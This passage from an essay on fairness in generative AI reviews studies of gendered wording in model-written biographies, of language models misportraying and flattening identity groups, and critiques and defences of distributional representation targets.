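Equal standing also depends on how a model describes the people it includes. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) studied this with a method they call GAS(P). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. Some prompts did not specify a gender, and others asked for a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

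A program assigned a gender to each text from the open prompts by counting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". It was right more than 99.6 per cent of the time on texts for which the researchers had specified a gender. It could classify 98 per cent of Llama's texts and 94 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 80 per cent of GPT-3.5's, and the researchers discarded the rest.

They then looked for words that were unusually common in the texts about one gender, separately for each occupation and model. This produced four lists of words to compare:

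- words typical of women when the model supplied the gender
- words typical of men when the model supplied the gender
- words typical of women when the prompt asked for a woman
- words typical of men when the prompt asked for a man

The comparison uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. For each word on a list from the open prompts, a program finds the closest word on the "asked for a woman" list and measures the distance. It repeats this for the "asked for a man" list and averages the results:

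score = average distance to the "woman" list − average distance to the "man" list

If those averages were 0.3 and 0.5, the score would be −0.2, meaning the words are closer to those the model uses when asked for a woman. A score of 0 would mean the words lean neither way. The researchers removed pronouns first because those would differ anyway.

On average, all three models wrote about women more often than men, and more often than expected from women's share of the American workforce. Women's share was higher in GPT-4o-mini and Llama than in the older GPT-3.5. But an earlier version of the paper by Mickel and colleagues notes that women's share hardly changed for some manual jobs that men dominate, such as plumber and carpenter.

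Even with more women in the texts, the models described women and men differently. The scores leaned towards "woman" for women and towards "man" for men in every occupation and model with enough texts to analyse. Words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy were more typical of women, while words related to sports and basketball were more typical of men. One group of words typical of women contained "woman" and "female", and men had no equivalent, which is another case of ex-nomination.

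The score doesn't measure how much of the biographies was the same, because the lists contain only words that already differed between women and men. Some resemblance is also to be expected, because once a model has written "she", the rest of the text continues much as it would after a request for a woman. But the result does rule out the reassuring possibility that the models write the same biography for everyone and choose the pronoun at random.

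Whether the differences are harmful is open to interpretation, since many of the words are compliments. Mickel and colleagues argue that praise for inspiring, prize-winning women credits success to individual effort and hides the obstacles other women face. They also think that linking women with diversity and advocacy makes women responsible for fixing inequality. Fraser's idea of excessive difference supports this reading. A female engineer whose biography makes her an example to others carries a burden that a male engineer described as liking basketball does not. Still, the models' outputs did not fit every stereotype. In the earlier version of the study, words about family were more typical of men.

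From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the genders that the model supplied came to resemble more closely, on average, those that prompts requested. The resemblance doubled for software engineers, cooks and chefs. Women's share of the texts also grew, but comparing two models cannot establish that one change caused the other. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

Tests that use pictures of one person can miss similar problems. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) reports that image models produced more stereotyped results for pictures of two people than for pictures of one. A model could draw equal numbers of women and men when it drew them separately and still usually make the man the boss when it drew them together.

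### When a model imitates a group

Some companies now offer language models as substitutes for survey participants, which requires a model to answer as a member of a particular group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4, and collected 100 answers for each identity and question. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.

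When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models often gave answers that resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 spoke as a person with impaired vision and mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers' explanation for the resemblance is that web text rarely identifies its author's group, so text that mentions a group may well come from outsiders.

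The effect mostly disappeared for White people when the topic was politics, and it did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' own members did for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of them. When answering as non-binary people, the models tended to produce complaints that people ignored their pronouns. Among the human participants, one person used both "he" and "they", and another discussed who counts as non-binary.

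Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its answers incoherent, yet they were still less varied than people's by three of the four measures. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" helped more. It usually brought the answers for Black women and men closer to what members of those groups had written, though it helped less for White people.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests in the summer of 2023, so the results don't show how well current models imitate people. The researchers expected the problem to last as long as developers trained models to predict the most likely web text. The findings matter for default outputs because prompt rewriting also works by adding identity labels. A product that added "with impaired vision" to some story requests could reach its target share of characters with impaired vision but have them keep mentioning what they cannot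 see.

### Inclusion in place of power

Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, objects more broadly to promises of inclusion. When critics show that a technology harms a group, its makers often admit the fault and promise a more inclusive version. Hoffmann argues that this response leaves the makers in charge and turns a dispute about power into a design task. The companies gain praise and more detailed data about their users, and may also avoid regulation.

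For example, after reports that users were harassing transgender people on the dating app Tinder, the company added more gender options and advertised the change. Hoffmann objects that this did not make the company accountable for the harassment and left transgender users to manage their own safety. Similarly, when researchers showed that facial recognition worked worse on darker faces, Microsoft announced improvements and IBM released a more balanced collection of faces. Improving the system reduces the errors but does not settle whether anyone should build it. Hoffmann describes a "near total absence of the word 'no'" in discussions of data ethics.

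The essay is about data technologies in general, but its warning also applies to generative AI. A company's model can depict equal numbers of female and male engineers even if the company hires and promotes no women. In *Rethinking Recognition*, Fraser similarly warns that struggles for recognition can displace struggles over wealth, although they can also support those struggles if people approach recognition in the right way.

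Hoffmann gives good reasons to distrust inclusion as a substitute for other reforms, but they are weaker reasons against including people. A model that drew only men would not give women any more power, and Hoffmann does not measure whether more inclusive pictures reduce the pressure for deeper change. Hoffmann also presents the essay's survey of inclusion efforts as provocative, not definitive.

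### Groups that may prefer to stay out

The lack of a way to refuse matters most for people who don't want a model to depict them at all. Being visible in records has often been dangerous. Hoffmann notes that special censuses of Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee people prepared the way for their forced removal, and that American officials used census data to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

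A model usually needs pictures of real members of a group to draw the group well, and collecting them can be intrusive, even though the faces it generates are not records of real people. Hoffmann cites a case in which low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people to make a face dataset more diverse. A community might also object to strangers generating images of its ceremonies, or to a company profiting from such images without sharing the proceeds.

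If a group has asked to be left out, its absence is different from neglect. It would be hard to call that absence erasure under Liu and colleagues' definition, because honouring the request would not obviously repeat an unjust pattern. A minimum-presence rule applied to every group would override the request.

Setting a group's share to zero excludes every member, including those who want to appear. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed a Bangladeshi woman who found nobody from her Indigenous community in the pictures, and she would have found the same if the community's leaders had asked for it to be left out. A developer could reduce this conflict by leaving the group out of default pictures but still letting the model draw members who ask for pictures of themselves.

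### The case for keeping a target

Supporters of distributional targets can grant much of this and still defend them, partly because other people can check whether a model meets them. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* compared more than 7,200 GPT-4 Turbo stories about weddings and other life events in India with the country's census. The stories heavily over-represented the dominant religious and caste groups, even when prompts encouraged diversity. If OpenAI claimed to have fixed this, anyone with access to the model could repeat the count. A claim that the stories now supported parity of participation would be much harder to test.

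Counting also has drawbacks. *Numbers will not save us* (2021), an article on data activism, warns that communities can end up responsible for documenting harms that the state already knows about. This is a good argument for making developers do the counting, but a weaker one against counting at all.

The evidence on portrayal also depends on people appearing in the outputs. A group cannot be portrayed well if it never appears, although appearing does not guarantee a good portrayal. Mickel and colleagues could not study how the models described non-binary people, because there were too few to analyse. Their program found none in the headcount, for which GPT-3.5 and Llama each wrote 12,600 texts. At the 1.6 per cent share of the American population that they cite, there would have been about 200 per model. The true number may not be zero, because the program would have missed anyone whom a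 text called "they" without a word such as "non-binary". Similarly, nobody could assess how Midjourney portrayed women in the 56 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* for which it depicted none.

A target can also include how groups are portrayed. GAS(P) compares how often words occur in texts about women and men, so it too compares distributions. Pan, Raj and Zhu's *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* describes a way to find links between groups and descriptions that researchers did not specify in advance. A developer could use such methods to aim for outputs in which female and male engineers win awards equally often, but would still have to decide which differences to remove. For example, leaving discrimination out of every biography might make them read the same for everyone but omit something important about a woman's career.

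The strongest reply is that a model's default outputs always have some distribution, whether or not anyone chose it. A developer that releases a model after rejecting every numerical target has accepted whatever shares the training data, filters and tuning produced. Leaving gender unstated, as many of the animal stories do, still produces a distribution, with a share for neutral characters. Even if people reached a decision through the public debate Engelmann and Susser want, developers would have to turn it into a share, or a range of shares, before they could apply it to a model.

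This reply shows that developers cannot avoid choosing shares, but not that any particular share is just. Engelmann and Susser also accept that inaccuracy can be a useful sign of injustice, so the remaining disagreement is about what a good match proves. Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure combines the two approaches because it requires both a stated alternative and an unjust pattern. A developer that aimed for 34 per cent women among chief executives would have to name the unjust pattern it wanted to avoid, and critics could then challenge the number or the reason for it.
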